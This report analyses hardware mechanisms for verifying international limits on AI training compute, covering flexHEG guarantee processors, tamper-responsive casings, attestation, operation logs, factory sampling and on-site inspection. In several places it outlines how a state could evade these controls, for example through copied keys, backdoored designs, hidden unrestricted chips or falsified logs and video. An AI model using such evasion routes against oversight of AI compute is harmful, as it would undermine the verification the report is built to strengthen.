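The main attraction is speed. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices of this general kind in as little as several months, whereas chips with new built-in mechanisms would take several years to become a meaningful part of the world's AI compute. The devices may also be easier to trust, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing and rivals could make them together in an older factory. By contrast, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

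Even if a device works within several months, the full system may take longer. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network version at scale, and that planning a secure neutral data centre needs further research. They assume that small data centres could train a large model together, so those would need the hardware too. An owner that stopped cooperating would also still have its unrestricted chips. To make ending cooperation less attractive, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install mutual kill switches, which would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. The switches would remove much of the difference between keeping old chips and replacing them, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them.

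The disruption to owners could be slight. Baker roughly estimates that inspectors would need to examine about 0.023% of all chips each year, chosen at random, to have a 90% chance of catching a violation that involved 10,000 chips for a year. Even if examining one chip put a hundred out of use for a day, owners would lose only about 0.006% of their chip time (0.023% × 100 / 365). This leaves out the inspectors' salaries and any new monitoring hardware.

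### Retrofitting them

Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They adopt a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers of two to five years to develop ideal mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat without getting caught. Writing in 2025, they did not subtract the year that had passed because they knew of no significant progress since the estimate. They then add one to two years to retrofit chips that inspectors are already tracking, or perhaps four to produce new ones. Together these figures suggest three to seven years for a retrofit and six to nine for replacement. Less secure mechanisms might be ready within months.

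Technicians would have to fit the enclosures in front of inspectors, or in a workshop the parties supervised jointly, and someone would then have to authenticate the result. The owner would be unable to use the chips in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie use 5% and 10% as illustrative figures for how much security features might add to the cost of a new device. For an H100, that would be roughly $1,600 to $3,100, excluding labour and lost time. Retrofitting could therefore be far cheaper than replacement, even if the true figure were several times higher.

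Engineers can't add controls to silicon that already exists, so a retrofit would have to rely on an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, which Scher and Thiergart mention as one possible design. Anyone who got through the enclosure without setting it off would have an ordinary unrestricted chip. A chip designed to be controlled could have some defences of its own, such as fuses that disable it.

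Retrofitting probably makes most sense for recent chips in large clusters, where technicians could modify thousands of identical machines in one visit. A room with a mix of older models might need several enclosure designs, and its owner might prefer to take compensation and let inspectors destroy the chips.

### Missiles, nerve agents and reactor fuel

Rivals have destroyed declared weapons in front of each other before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union took about three years to eliminate over 2,600 missiles, a count from the US statement that Baker cites. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. According to Scher and colleagues, each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The treaty took effect in 1994, and the US State Department announced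 in 2001 that the parties had met the final limits.

Even so, the parties argued about what destruction meant. Baker reports that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. A chip agreement could lead to similar disputes over detached memory or half-melted circuit boards unless its annex on destruction was very specific.

The comparison fails mainly on scale and ownership. Eliminating 2,600 missiles in three years meant two or three a day. The missiles were large, had no civilian use, and belonged to governments. Destroying two million chips in three years would mean about 1,800 a day, most of them owned by companies that were making money from them.

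The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a better precedent for binding private industry. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with it. The convention's members declared 97 production facilities, most of which they have verifiably destroyed. They also declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The deadline for destroying these was 2007, later extended to 2012, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. Much of the delay came from the danger of handling and burning the agents, which chips would not present. But hardly anyone wanted old nerve agent, whereas used AI chips have buyers all over the world, so guarding the chips would matter more than having the facilities to destroy them.

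The closest precedent for replacing chips is the conversion of research reactors. Many of these once ran on highly enriched uranium, which states can also use in bombs. Since 1978 a US programme has helped operators switch to low-enriched fuel, in which less than 20% of the uranium is uranium-235, and more than a hundred reactors have converted or closed. Operators could do the same work with the safer fuel, and the United States and Russia, which had supplied most of the original fuel, took much of it back. A chip agreement could copy this exchange by having the manufacturer collect an old chip whenever it delivers a controlled one.

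Converting reactors to less enriched uranium was slow, partly because researchers had to develop denser fuels to keep the reactors performing well. After more than four decades, a few high-performance reactors still have no suitable replacement fuel. If controlled chips turned out noticeably slower than unrestricted ones, the owners of the largest clusters would have the same reason to delay.

Exchanging chips would also be riskier than exchanging reactor fuel, for two reasons. First, the composition of low-enriched uranium makes it unsuitable for a bomb, and an operator would need an enrichment plant to change that, whereas a controlled chip may contain the same arithmetic circuits as an unrestricted one, with only the guarantee processor and the casing to restrict its use. Second, the United States and Russia already had far more bomb material than the reactors contained, so the returned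 fuel hardly added to their strength, but an American or Chinese company that collected millions of working AI chips would add considerably to its country's strength. Inspectors would therefore have to meet the old chips at the factory gate and see them destroyed or sealed.

### How long replacement would take, and who would pay

The parties could start by counting and guarding the old chips and destroying those that nobody wanted. Most retrofitting and replacement would have to wait for robust controls, which are probably years away. Owners would also resist giving up useful chips before they had replacements.

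Once factories could make controlled chips in volume, replacement might go quite fast. If the world's stock grows by a factor g in a year, and few chips retire, that year's production makes up a fraction 1 − 1/g of the closing stock. Replacing the whole stock at the same rate would then take

g / (g − 1) years.

With the tripling that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, this comes to 3/2 years, or 18 months. Production probably rose during the year, so at December's rate replacement might take less than 12 months. If growth had slowed to 50% a year by the time replacement began, it would take three years. These figures refer to computing capacity, not numbers of physical chips.

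But this calculation counts every new chip as a replacement, so the world's capacity would not grow for 18 months. Companies that had planned to triple theirs would object. If only half of production went to replacing old chips, replacement would take three years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let the executive council cap annual production at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest expansion. A cap would make a secret build-up harder but keep the old chips in service longer.

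A gentler plan would let owners use their existing chips until they wore out and require only that the replacements be controlled. This would cost little, because owners replace chips every few years anyway. But the unrestricted chips would need guarding throughout, and inspectors would have to collect them at the end, when owners had the least reason to look after them.

Immediately replacing a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents could cost roughly $630 billion, at about $31,000 each. The true figure should be lower, since newer chips provide more computation for the money. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. The amount would be hard to settle because the treaty itself would reduce the market value of unrestricted chips.

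Who pays for the old chips affects how complete the census is. If owners bear the loss, they have a reason to hide chips. If a government pays a fixed sum for each chip, people will come forward, but some will bring broken chips or ones they bought cheaply for the purpose. Payments would have to depend on the chip's model and whether it works.

Compulsory replacement would also be a windfall for chip manufacturers, above all Nvidia. China would dislike paying an American company to replace its chips with ones that limit what China can do. It could insist on producing its own controlled chips, but its domestic supply chain is still emerging, so replacement there would probably take longer than in the United States, which would have to decide whether to wait.

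### Why each side fears going first

A timetable can look fair and still frighten both sides. For example, suppose state A has 7,000,000 unrestricted chips and state B has 1,000,000, all equally fast. They agree to retire them in four stages, each covering 25% of the initial stock. Suppose also that the training run both sides most fear would take 500,000 chips.

| Stages completed | A's chips | B's chips | Difference | Ratio |
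|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 7 to 1 |
| One | 5,250,000 | 750,000 | 4,500,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Two | 3,500,000 | 500,000 | 3,000,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Three | 1,750,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The ratio stays the same until the end, but both governments can object. A can object that it gives up seven chips for every one that B gives up. B can reply that after three stages it has too few chips for the feared training run, while A has enough for three such runs at once.

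The order within a stage also matters. If B goes first in the third stage and A then backs out, B has 250,000 chips against A's 3,500,000, a ratio of 14 to 1. If A goes first and B backs out, A still has 1,750,000 against B's 500,000. A can therefore go first without falling behind B until the last stage, when it would be left with no chips against B's 250,000. Any chips B had kept out of the census would also matter more as A's stock shrank.

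Smaller stages would reduce the danger. With twenty stages of 5%, A would risk only 350,000 chips at a time by going first. But if each stage had to wait for an updated register, and updates came every 90 days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, twenty stages would take about five years, while four stages would take about one year.

Alternatively, both sides could put the chips for a stage in storage under joint seal, and destroy them only after inspectors had confirmed that both lots were complete. If B failed to deliver, A could break the seals on its own chips and recover them. Sealing is a poor permanent solution because it is easy to reverse, but that is useful here because neither side has to destroy its chips relying only on the other's promise.

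Giving each side a controlled chip for every old one it surrendered would also help, because neither would lose capacity for permitted work and A could more easily defend its larger sacrifice at home. B would still worry about A's remaining unrestricted chips after the third stage.

The parties might also set equal ceilings, as START did, instead of equal percentages. In this example, a ceiling of 1,000,000 would require A to retire six million chips before B retired any. The INF Treaty required both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered, and the Soviet Union eliminated about twice as many as the United States, so a government will sometimes accept larger cuts than its rival to reach an equal result. But both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons after the last of those missiles was gone. A state that had retired all its unrestricted chips would have no such reserve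 if its rival turned out to have kept some.

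## How can an inspector tell that a replacement chip enforces the agreed controls?

To an inspector, a controlled chip is a sealed box in a rack that looks the same whether its controls work, are flawed or are missing. Opening it may destroy what she came to check. She can send it an electronic query and get a signed answer, but that answer is weak evidence if somebody has copied the signing key or broken into the casing, or if the chip's designers or builders left a way around its controls.

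In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware and judged that the flexHEG offers the most comprehensive architecture for verification. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the flexHEG's engineering and is a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report on its international uses.

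### What the guarantee processor sees

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the chip it monitors because it doesn't have to run AI models. Its makers could also publish the design without giving away a chip company's trade secrets.

The processor's position on the AI chip's only data path, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, matters more than its speed. The processor also controls the encryption keys for messages between chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. One chip in a training run does much the same arithmetic as a chip doing other AI work, so traffic among thousands of chips is better evidence than any single chip's arithmetic that they are training one large model.

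Traffic alone doesn't show how much a chip computed between messages. The guarantee processor could get that information from the AI chip's performance counters, memory or power use, and an owner who wanted to falsify the record would have to make all of these sources agree. The processor could also repeat small, randomly chosen pieces of the calculation and compare the results. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like it to have as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total.

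Encryption also takes computing power. By one rough estimate, encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Encrypting traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

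Petrie and Aarne think that the most promising part for outsiders to modify is the network card, which already carries traffic between servers and often encrypts it. Data centres can swap network cards without redesigning the AI chip. But in Nvidia's NVL72 system, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the chips exchange data over separate links that bypass the network cards. An interlock on the cards would monitor each server's network traffic but not the data on these links, so the enclosure might have to surround the whole rack.

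### How the casing responds to tampering

An enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that a break-in leaves marks for an inspector to find, or tamper-responsive, so that it reacts to a break-in at once. If the agreement only requires proof of past use, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because a state that wants to look compliant can't let inspectors find broken casings. If the device has to enforce rules on an owner who has openly left the agreement, it needs to be tamper-responsive, because that owner doesn't mind leaving marks. It has to disable the AI chip before anyone can remove the controls.

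A common way to detect a break-in is to run a fine conducting mesh through the device's walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is cut. Other sensors can detect changes in temperature or radiation, and a battery keeps the sensors working while the device is unplugged or in transit. When a sensor trips, the device erases its secret keys. It could also disable the chip, either by discharging capacitors through the chip's circuits or by triggering thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing hardware, but the manufacturer would have to design in the switches from the start.

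A third arrangement needs no battery. The device derives its key from the physical properties of the enclosure wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that reading the key may take seconds, which could be too slow against some attacks, and suggest adding active sensors.

Heat and repairs make AI chips harder to enclose than the small security devices that have used secure casings for decades. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the casing to cool it. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians can't open a casing to replace a failed part, the owner may lose everything inside it. Manufacturers could include spare chips, or the parties could treat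 a whole rack or data centre as the enclosure. Larger enclosures are easier to design and fit, but a single break-in exposes many chips.

In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating for physical security under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best current casings. They can't estimate how much this would cost for each additional device.

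Whether training limits can be enforced depends mainly on that unknown cost. If each chip takes a skilled team several weeks in a specialised laboratory, a government might remove the controls from a handful of chips but not from the thousands needed for a large training run. Ansari thinks attacks on individual chips would be uneconomic at that scale, and concludes that casings need only make cheating expensive and detectable. This reasoning would fail if a government found a flaw in the firmware, because it could then exploit the flaw on every device it owned.

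### How rules and licences reach the chip

Someone loads new rules by sending the guarantee processor a file of new firmware, the basic software that controls it, with a set of digital signatures. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and checks each signature against its list of authorised signers. It installs the file only if at least k of the n listed parties have signed, counting each party once.

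With five signers and k set at four, for example, no government could change the rules alone, and any two could block a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small adjustments within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite. An update could also change the list of signers, and the parties would have to guard the power to do this most carefully. Hardware design can't settle who should hold the keys, which is a political question.

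An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it. If the device is for verification only, this does little harm, because its signed statements show which rules it is running. An enforcement system, however, needs operating licences. Each licence is a signed message that lets the device run for a set period and specifies the oldest firmware version it may use. The guarantee processor keeps time with a protected clock and stops the AI chip when the licence runs out. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip would instead drop to 1% of its normal performance.

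Staff could deliver licences without an internet connection, either by carrying them in on a storage device or by sending them through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel only one way. A military data centre could then receive licences without exposing its computers to the outside. An owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months, but weekly licences would be a burden and would make any failure to deliver them more disruptive. If the device counted computing cycles instead of time, an owner could save up their allowance by leaving chips idle.

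Inspectors could test the controls directly by letting the licences on a few randomly chosen chips lapse and confirming that the chips stop working. They could also send the chips a rule update with too few signatures and confirm that the chips reject it. These tests would catch missing or broken controls, but a chip with a hidden bypass could pass all of them.

### From the inspector's challenge to the signed reply

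The inspector would rely on attestation for everyday checks. The H100 already has several of the necessary parts, including a key fused into the chip at manufacture, signed reports, and a start-up check of the firmware's signature. An exchange with a flexHEG might go as follows.

1. Before the device leaves the factory, it receives or generates a private key, which should never leave it. The matching public key goes into a register. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own copy, so that anyone can compare them.
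2. When the device starts, it checks the signatures on the guarantee processor's firmware and records the firmware's hash.
3. The inspector picks a long random number, the challenge. She sends it with a question, such as whether a model with a certain hash took fewer than 10^24 operations to train, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.
4. The guarantee processor consults its log and writes a reply containing the challenge, its own identity, the firmware's hash, the time and a yes or no.
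5. It signs the reply with its private key.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the register. She also confirms that the reply contains her random number and that the firmware's hash belongs to a version the parties have approved.

If everything matches, the inspector knows that something holding the private key signed this exact reply after she chose the number. The owner can't have replayed an old reply or changed "no" to "yes" on the way, but she learns nothing else about the model.

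A signed reply is reliable only if several assumptions hold. The key must exist only inside the device. If someone copied it at the factory, another computer could sign valid replies for a chip that was violating the controls. The approved firmware must count correctly, and the wiring must still force all traffic past the guarantee processor. The signatures must also be hard to forge, so Petrie and Aarne recommend a method that would resist quantum computers. The reply doesn't show which building the device is in, so inspectors must check that separately after installation.

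*Double Blind Evals* (2026) states that commercial attestation assumes the company running the computers and the company that made the chip won't collude, which they would have to do to deceive a customer. A bank renting chips from a cloud company can reasonably assume this, but a treaty party can't when a rival's government has power over both companies. This is the main reason commercial attestation, however well made, would not satisfy a treaty party.

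### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training compute is a useful test of the design because no single chip has a record of the total. Ordinary accounting is easy to cheat. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer claims to use 80% of a data centre to answer users' questions and 20% for training, when all of it is being used for one training run. The developer could also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones.

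The proposed solution is to attach a record of past work to the data. Each guarantee processor starts with its chip's memory empty and its count at zero. It keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it sends the log first. The receiver copies any new lines and, where both logs have a line for the same chip, keeps the higher count.

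A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
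| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's log now correctly adds up to 3,000. With running totals, B would have reported 3,000, and A would have added that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. The separate lines take up little space. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large run typically exchange.

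An owner could still try to hide some of the operations used in training by performing them elsewhere, perhaps on hidden unrestricted chips, and bringing in the result disguised as ordinary data. The guarantee processor would log the hash and size of everything that came from outside. An auditor could inspect the data and sign a statement that people had produced it. Without that statement, the system could delay the data's use. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and outside data were held for three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and give 30 months.) Small amounts could enter freely, as long as the log kept a running total. Delays of months would be impractical for a service that answers users' questions, because it takes in new data all the time, and auditors would find it hard to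 vouch for so much material.

The scheme also assumes that each guarantee processor can count its own chip's operations accurately. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this but don't choose one. Because the log tracks data, it can miss computation whose results the owner discarded, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

Even so, counting operations is one of the easier checks. Determining whether a run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn, would require a record of which operations the chips performed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. No single device could store that much data for long, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne consider this a substantial research project.

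### Whose design?

Even a perfect factory would produce flawed devices from a flawed design. Aarne and Petrie expect that a treaty body would first adopt a better-than-nothing interim standard based on existing technology. They describe three routes to a permanent standard, and the parties could combine them.

The quickest approach is for reviewers from each state to vet an existing design and request changes. Commercial designs are less suitable because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and their buyers are poorly placed to judge security. The security features may also be so entangled with the rest of a proprietary chip that other manufacturers can't copy them. Open-source projects are a better starting point. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security hardware, and seL4 is an operating-system core. But reviewers can miss a weakness that somebody planted on purpose. People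 have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and a government aware of that history might refuse to rely on any design it had not helped to make.

The parties could instead design the device together. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice, so a choice that made sense only as a hidden weakness would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and an enclosure can't be mathematically proved correct the way some software can. But as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, a state could steer the group towards an enclosure with a vulnerability that only its own laboratories knew about.

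If rivals can't work together even that far, each bloc could supply its own version of the same part. Every message would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret flaw in only one bloc's processor therefore couldn't make the device accept a false output. The outputs would still have to be compared inside a casing that both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. States outside both blocs could rely on the device if they didn't expect the blocs to collude. Duplication would add to the cost, though Aarne and Petrie hope the increase would be small compared with the price of the AI chip.

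This arrangement prevents forgery better than sabotage. Either bloc could stop the other's machines by deliberately making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would solve that problem if both blocs trusted a third supplier, but Petrie and Aarne warn that using more suppliers may increase the risk that one of them sabotages the chips.

The blocs could also make the casings for each other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to build them well. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing this with the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it might hide a way to shut down its rival's chips through the licence system. The parties would most likely adapt existing designs for the processor and its software, and create a new casing together.

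### Checking the factory

Once the parties agree on a design, they need to know that factories are building it. Aarne and Petrie propose placing staff from each major bloc at every production site, with cameras running continuously. Where possible, manufacturing machines would be locked so that they couldn't switch to a different chip design unless the treaty body's representative approved. Each finished guarantee processor would go to a testing site run by someone other than the manufacturer and chosen by lottery, so that a factory couldn't send bad chips to a friendly tester.

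Inspectors would also set aside a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for much harsher tests. Testers would feed them unexpected inputs and try to break into the casings to see whether the chips disabled themselves. They would also image some of the chips in detail to compare the circuits with the approved design.

The value of this sample depends on how many bad devices there are. As with random checks on a census list, if inspectors select each device with probability p, all n bad devices escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

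1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 1,000 bad devices and a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report labels the formula as the chance of sampling none, but that chance is the remaining 37%.)

| Bad devices | Chance of sampling at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
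| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The cost of testing depends on the size of the production run. Sampling one in a thousand from a run of a million devices means testing a thousand. If testing ruined the whole sample, the loss would be about $31 million at the H100 price used earlier. Sampling one in a hundred would cost ten times as much. Inspectors could save money by examining some guarantee processors before they are attached to expensive AI chips, but would then need to ensure that nobody swapped the processors.

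Testers may also select a bad device without recognising it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that testers might take detailed images of only part of the sample, because imaging is expensive. If they imaged one sampled device in ten, and the backdoor was visible only in the images, the effective sampling rate would fall to 1 in 10,000. The chance of catching 1,000 bad devices would then be under 10%. Comparing devices with the approved design also wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in that design.

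Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating. Ansari regards a backdoor planted across a whole production run as the more serious threat from governments, and a sample of 1 in 1,000 from a run of 100,000 devices would contain about a hundred backdoored ones. Sampling works worst when cheating takes only one compromised chip. Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to extract a powerful model from the controlled system, and the sample has a 0.1% chance of including it. That risk is more acceptable in an agreement that aims only to stop secret training than in one that must also keep models from leaking.

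Some of the other precautions would make up for a small sample. Each customer would receive a random assortment of devices, so a government that had corrupted 1,000 devices out of a million and bought a tenth of the output could expect to get only about a hundred of the corrupted ones. Independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie also propose paying intelligence agencies and others to try to corrupt the production line, and rewarding them if they succeed. They conclude that even an imperfect version of this system would probably make production harder to attack than other parts of the arrangement. That seems right for large batches, provided the safeguards are independent and one government can't bribe its way through several of them.

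### How far the hardware has got

Commercial attestation relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas where a chip can run a program without the machine's operator reading or changing it. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and later GB200 among the accelerators that have them. These products also encrypt the link between the AI chip and the ordinary processor beside it.

But Petrie and Aarne point out that the machine's owner can run other software without the protections. Researchers have published physical attacks on commercial attestation, and manufacturers generally don't claim it will withstand a sophisticated attacker who has the hardware. Ansari, relying on earlier work, also reports that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, though the company had indicated that a later generation would. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026)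 still listed communication between machines as one of the problems designers of production-ready systems had to solve.

Dedicated controls are much further from use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo seeking funders and research teams, expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that measured power use in detail. A power meter could supply a flexHEG with evidence, but it does not sit on the data path or stop anyone from using a chip. A year later, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attack.

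Ansari rated each mechanism by technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 for a basic concept to 9 for a system proven in use.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Currently deployable | 7 to 9 |
| Attestation built on commercial hardware | Near-term | 4 to 6 |
| Attestation that resists a government with the chip in its hands | Requires research and development | 2 to 3 |
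| FlexHEG, on-chip operation counting and hardware off-switches | Requires research and development | 2 to 3 |
| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative | 1 |

The 2024 memo rated the flexHEG's individual components between levels 2 and 6. The whole could still rate lower, because nobody had shown that the parts worked together. The ratings are one person's reading of published work. Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed, and acknowledged that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

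Petrie and Aarne wanted the flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. On Ansari's evidence, that target will be very hard to meet. Petrie and Aarne think deployment might take two to four years if outsiders can easily add the parts to existing hardware. If manufacturers have to build the parts into the chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, with one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 before the older generation stops being useful at the frontier. These periods begin only when a manufacturer starts serious work.

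Money for the early research should not be the main obstacle. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, less than the price of a thousand H100s. It would take the technology to level 5 or 6, meaning a mature prototype demonstrated in a realistic setting. They doubt that companies would do this early work in time on their own, because no firm has the right mixture of skills and incentives. After the programme, industry would still have to make the technology cheap and reliable enough for millions of chips.

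## How can installed chips be shown to stay controlled and in place?

A controlled chip may spend years in a building run by its owner, where staff can unplug it, open its rack or load it onto a truck. Aarne and Petrie write that an agreement could do without a register of installed chips if the casings were perfectly tamper-proof, the devices could block every violation by themselves, and nobody was worried about unrestricted chips. They think these conditions are very unlikely to all hold when states first depend on the devices. Until they do, inspectors have to know where each chip should be and check some of them in person. They can do this only at declared sites, so looking for hidden sites requires other methods.

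### Three kinds of inspection

Baker adapts nuclear inspectors' methods to declared data centres and chip stores, and describes three kinds of inspection. In a diversion inspection, inspectors check that the chips on a site's list are still there. In a tampering inspection, they check that nobody has altered the chips. In an undeclared-item inspection, they look for chips that are not on the list.

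Financial auditors do something similar to the first and third. They pick entries in a company's books and look for the goods, then pick goods in the warehouse and look for them in the books. Inspectors also need to check in both directions. If an operator has secretly sold 500 chips, inspectors will discover the loss only by starting from the list, because every chip still on the floor will be listed. If the operator has installed 500 extra chips, inspectors will find them only by starting from the floor, because every listed chip will be present. If the operator has bypassed the guarantee processors, both comparisons will match, and only examining the chips themselves can reveal the problem.

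Baker suggests doing several kinds of inspection on one visit, as the United States and Russia did under New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty.

### One visit

Suppose a data centre has declared 40,000 controlled chips in four halls, and six inspectors arrive with a few hours' notice. Baker recommends short notice and random timing because they leave an operator little time to cover anything up. Two inspectors go straight to the exits to check anything leaving the building or a hall the team hasn't yet inspected.

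The inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random from the site's entry in the register. The operator and the inspectors could each supply a secret number, and a computer would combine the two to make the draw. The operator then can't predict which chips the inspectors will ask for, and the inspectors can't steer the draw towards the most sensitive machines.

If inspectors choose a chip that an operator has sold, the operator might claim to have shipped it to another site that morning. Baker would prevent this excuse by requiring sites to keep every chip they receive for a minimum period before sending it on. The idea resembles the IAEA's "mailbox" declarations, in which a nuclear plant files its stock changes before it knows when inspectors will come and can't edit them later.

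At each rack, an inspector reads the chip's label and then has the chip sign a challenge, because anyone can copy a label. She compares the casing and its seals with earlier photographs and copies the chip's power log. A few chips might go to a laboratory for closer examination. If 200 (0.5%) of the listed chips were missing, the 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of including at least one.

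The team then checks the installed chips against the list. Inspectors count the chips in each hall, choose some rack positions at random from the floor plan, and look up the chips they find there. Guarding the exits matters most during this step. Without an inspector at the door of hall four, staff could wheel unlisted chips from there into hall one, which the team has already finished, while the team is counting hall two.

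Finally, the team walks through the offices, loading bays and plant rooms, which should contain no chips. Baker proposes giving inspectors chip-detection equipment but doesn't specify what kind. A thermal camera would reveal running machines but not unpowered chips in a covered crate, so inspectors also have to search by hand.

### Seals, cameras, plans and logs

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they would put seals on doors, cabinets and casings to show whether anyone has opened them since an inspector closed them. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have random marks on the inside, which its staff photograph before use and check against the photographs afterwards. Electronic seals send light around a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any break.

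Seals work well on a room of switched-off chips, but a working data centre needs frequent repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, had more than eight interruptions a day. If technicians opened a rack for half of these, a plain seal on the hall would be broken most days, and inspectors would learn very little from it. Electronic seals would be more useful, because inspectors could match each recorded opening to a repair report and ask about any without one.

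Aarne and Petrie suggest that a party both sides trust could install tamper-resistant cameras to watch the clusters. The video must show that nobody is interfering with the machines, but it must not reveal what they are computing, so the cameras might face the aisles and avoid screens. Aarne and Petrie see cameras as a way to extend inspections to more sites at less cost. But Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that people could stage a remote video inspection or use AI to generate a synthetic feed. Footage from a fixed, sealed camera that signs its own video would be harder to fake than a walk-through filmed by the operator's staff.

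Inspectors also check the building's layout, because both the chip count and the cameras could miss chips in a secret room. In what nuclear inspectors call design information verification, the operator declares the building's plan and the function of each room, and inspectors compare the plan with the actual building. Baker would then use satellite images and, if necessary, simple video and audio equipment to detect later construction. The site's total electricity use is a weak substitute for these checks, because a hidden room of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which is under half a percent of the load at a 360-megawatt site. To find the room, inspectors would have to measure the power supplied to each part of the building or find the cooling pipes.

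Power logs protect against slower attacks. Someone who wants to open a casing will probably switch the chip off first, possibly for weeks. Aarne and Petrie would have each device record when it was powered on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps at the next inspection. Because ordinary failures also cause gaps, inspectors would compare the gaps with repair reports and video. They would look most closely at cases such as a chip that was off for three weeks and came back in perfect order. An attacker who got into the chip might rewrite the log, but this would be harder to hide if the device had been sending signed copies to the treaty body every day.

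Chips are harder to watch in transit. Baker proposes monitoring shipments with cameras and carrying them in guarded vehicles with satellite positioning. A diversion inspection at the destination could later show that a chip had never arrived.

According to Baker, this scheme would have at least five layers of defence against moving many chips to undeclared places, but only three against tampering at declared ones: inspections, video and human sources. Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. Counting layers makes it look somewhat more reliable than it is, because the layers aren't independent. A government that controls a site can pressure staff who might report tampering, and may also be able to interfere with the cameras.

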